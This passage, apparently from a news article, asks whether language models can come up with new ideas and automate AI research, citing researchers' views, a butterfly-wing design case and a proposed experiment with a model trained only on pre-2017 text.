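It is also hard to tell whether a system's idea is new. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind researcher, compares a language model to a net that has holes however densely it is woven. His company, Unreasonable Labs, combines language models with symbolic reasoning. As evidence that this works, the company says its system designed a strong, flexible and light sheet for 3D printing, structured like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and got a similar design, which looked passable to them, though they are not engineers. Scientists have been publishing papers on such structures for decades, so the idea may have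 come from both systems' training data.

Sarma and colleagues describe a strong version of the missing-idea claim, in which current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the designs that would. Adam Marblestone, who used to work at DeepMind, thinks a scaled-up model might invent a way for AI to keep learning after training, "because it's a researcher". But he doubts this will happen soon, because he expects language models to have trouble thinking outside the current paradigm. Others expect automated AI researchers within a year or two.

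Sarma and colleagues point out that AI companies keep the best data on how much AI contributes to AI research private, and that the public evidence consists largely of reports by employees with an interest in the answer. They add that automating more of the work does not necessarily speed up progress, since keeping the current pace may take more and more work. Genewein and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, say that the automation of AI research has only just begun.

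An experiment on a past idea could test the strong claim more directly. Researchers could train a language model only on text from before 2017, give it computers to run experiments on, and see whether it invents the transformer or something as good. If it did, the computation it used would be an estimate of how much it takes to find that idea. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a model trained on so much less text might be a worse researcher than today's models.
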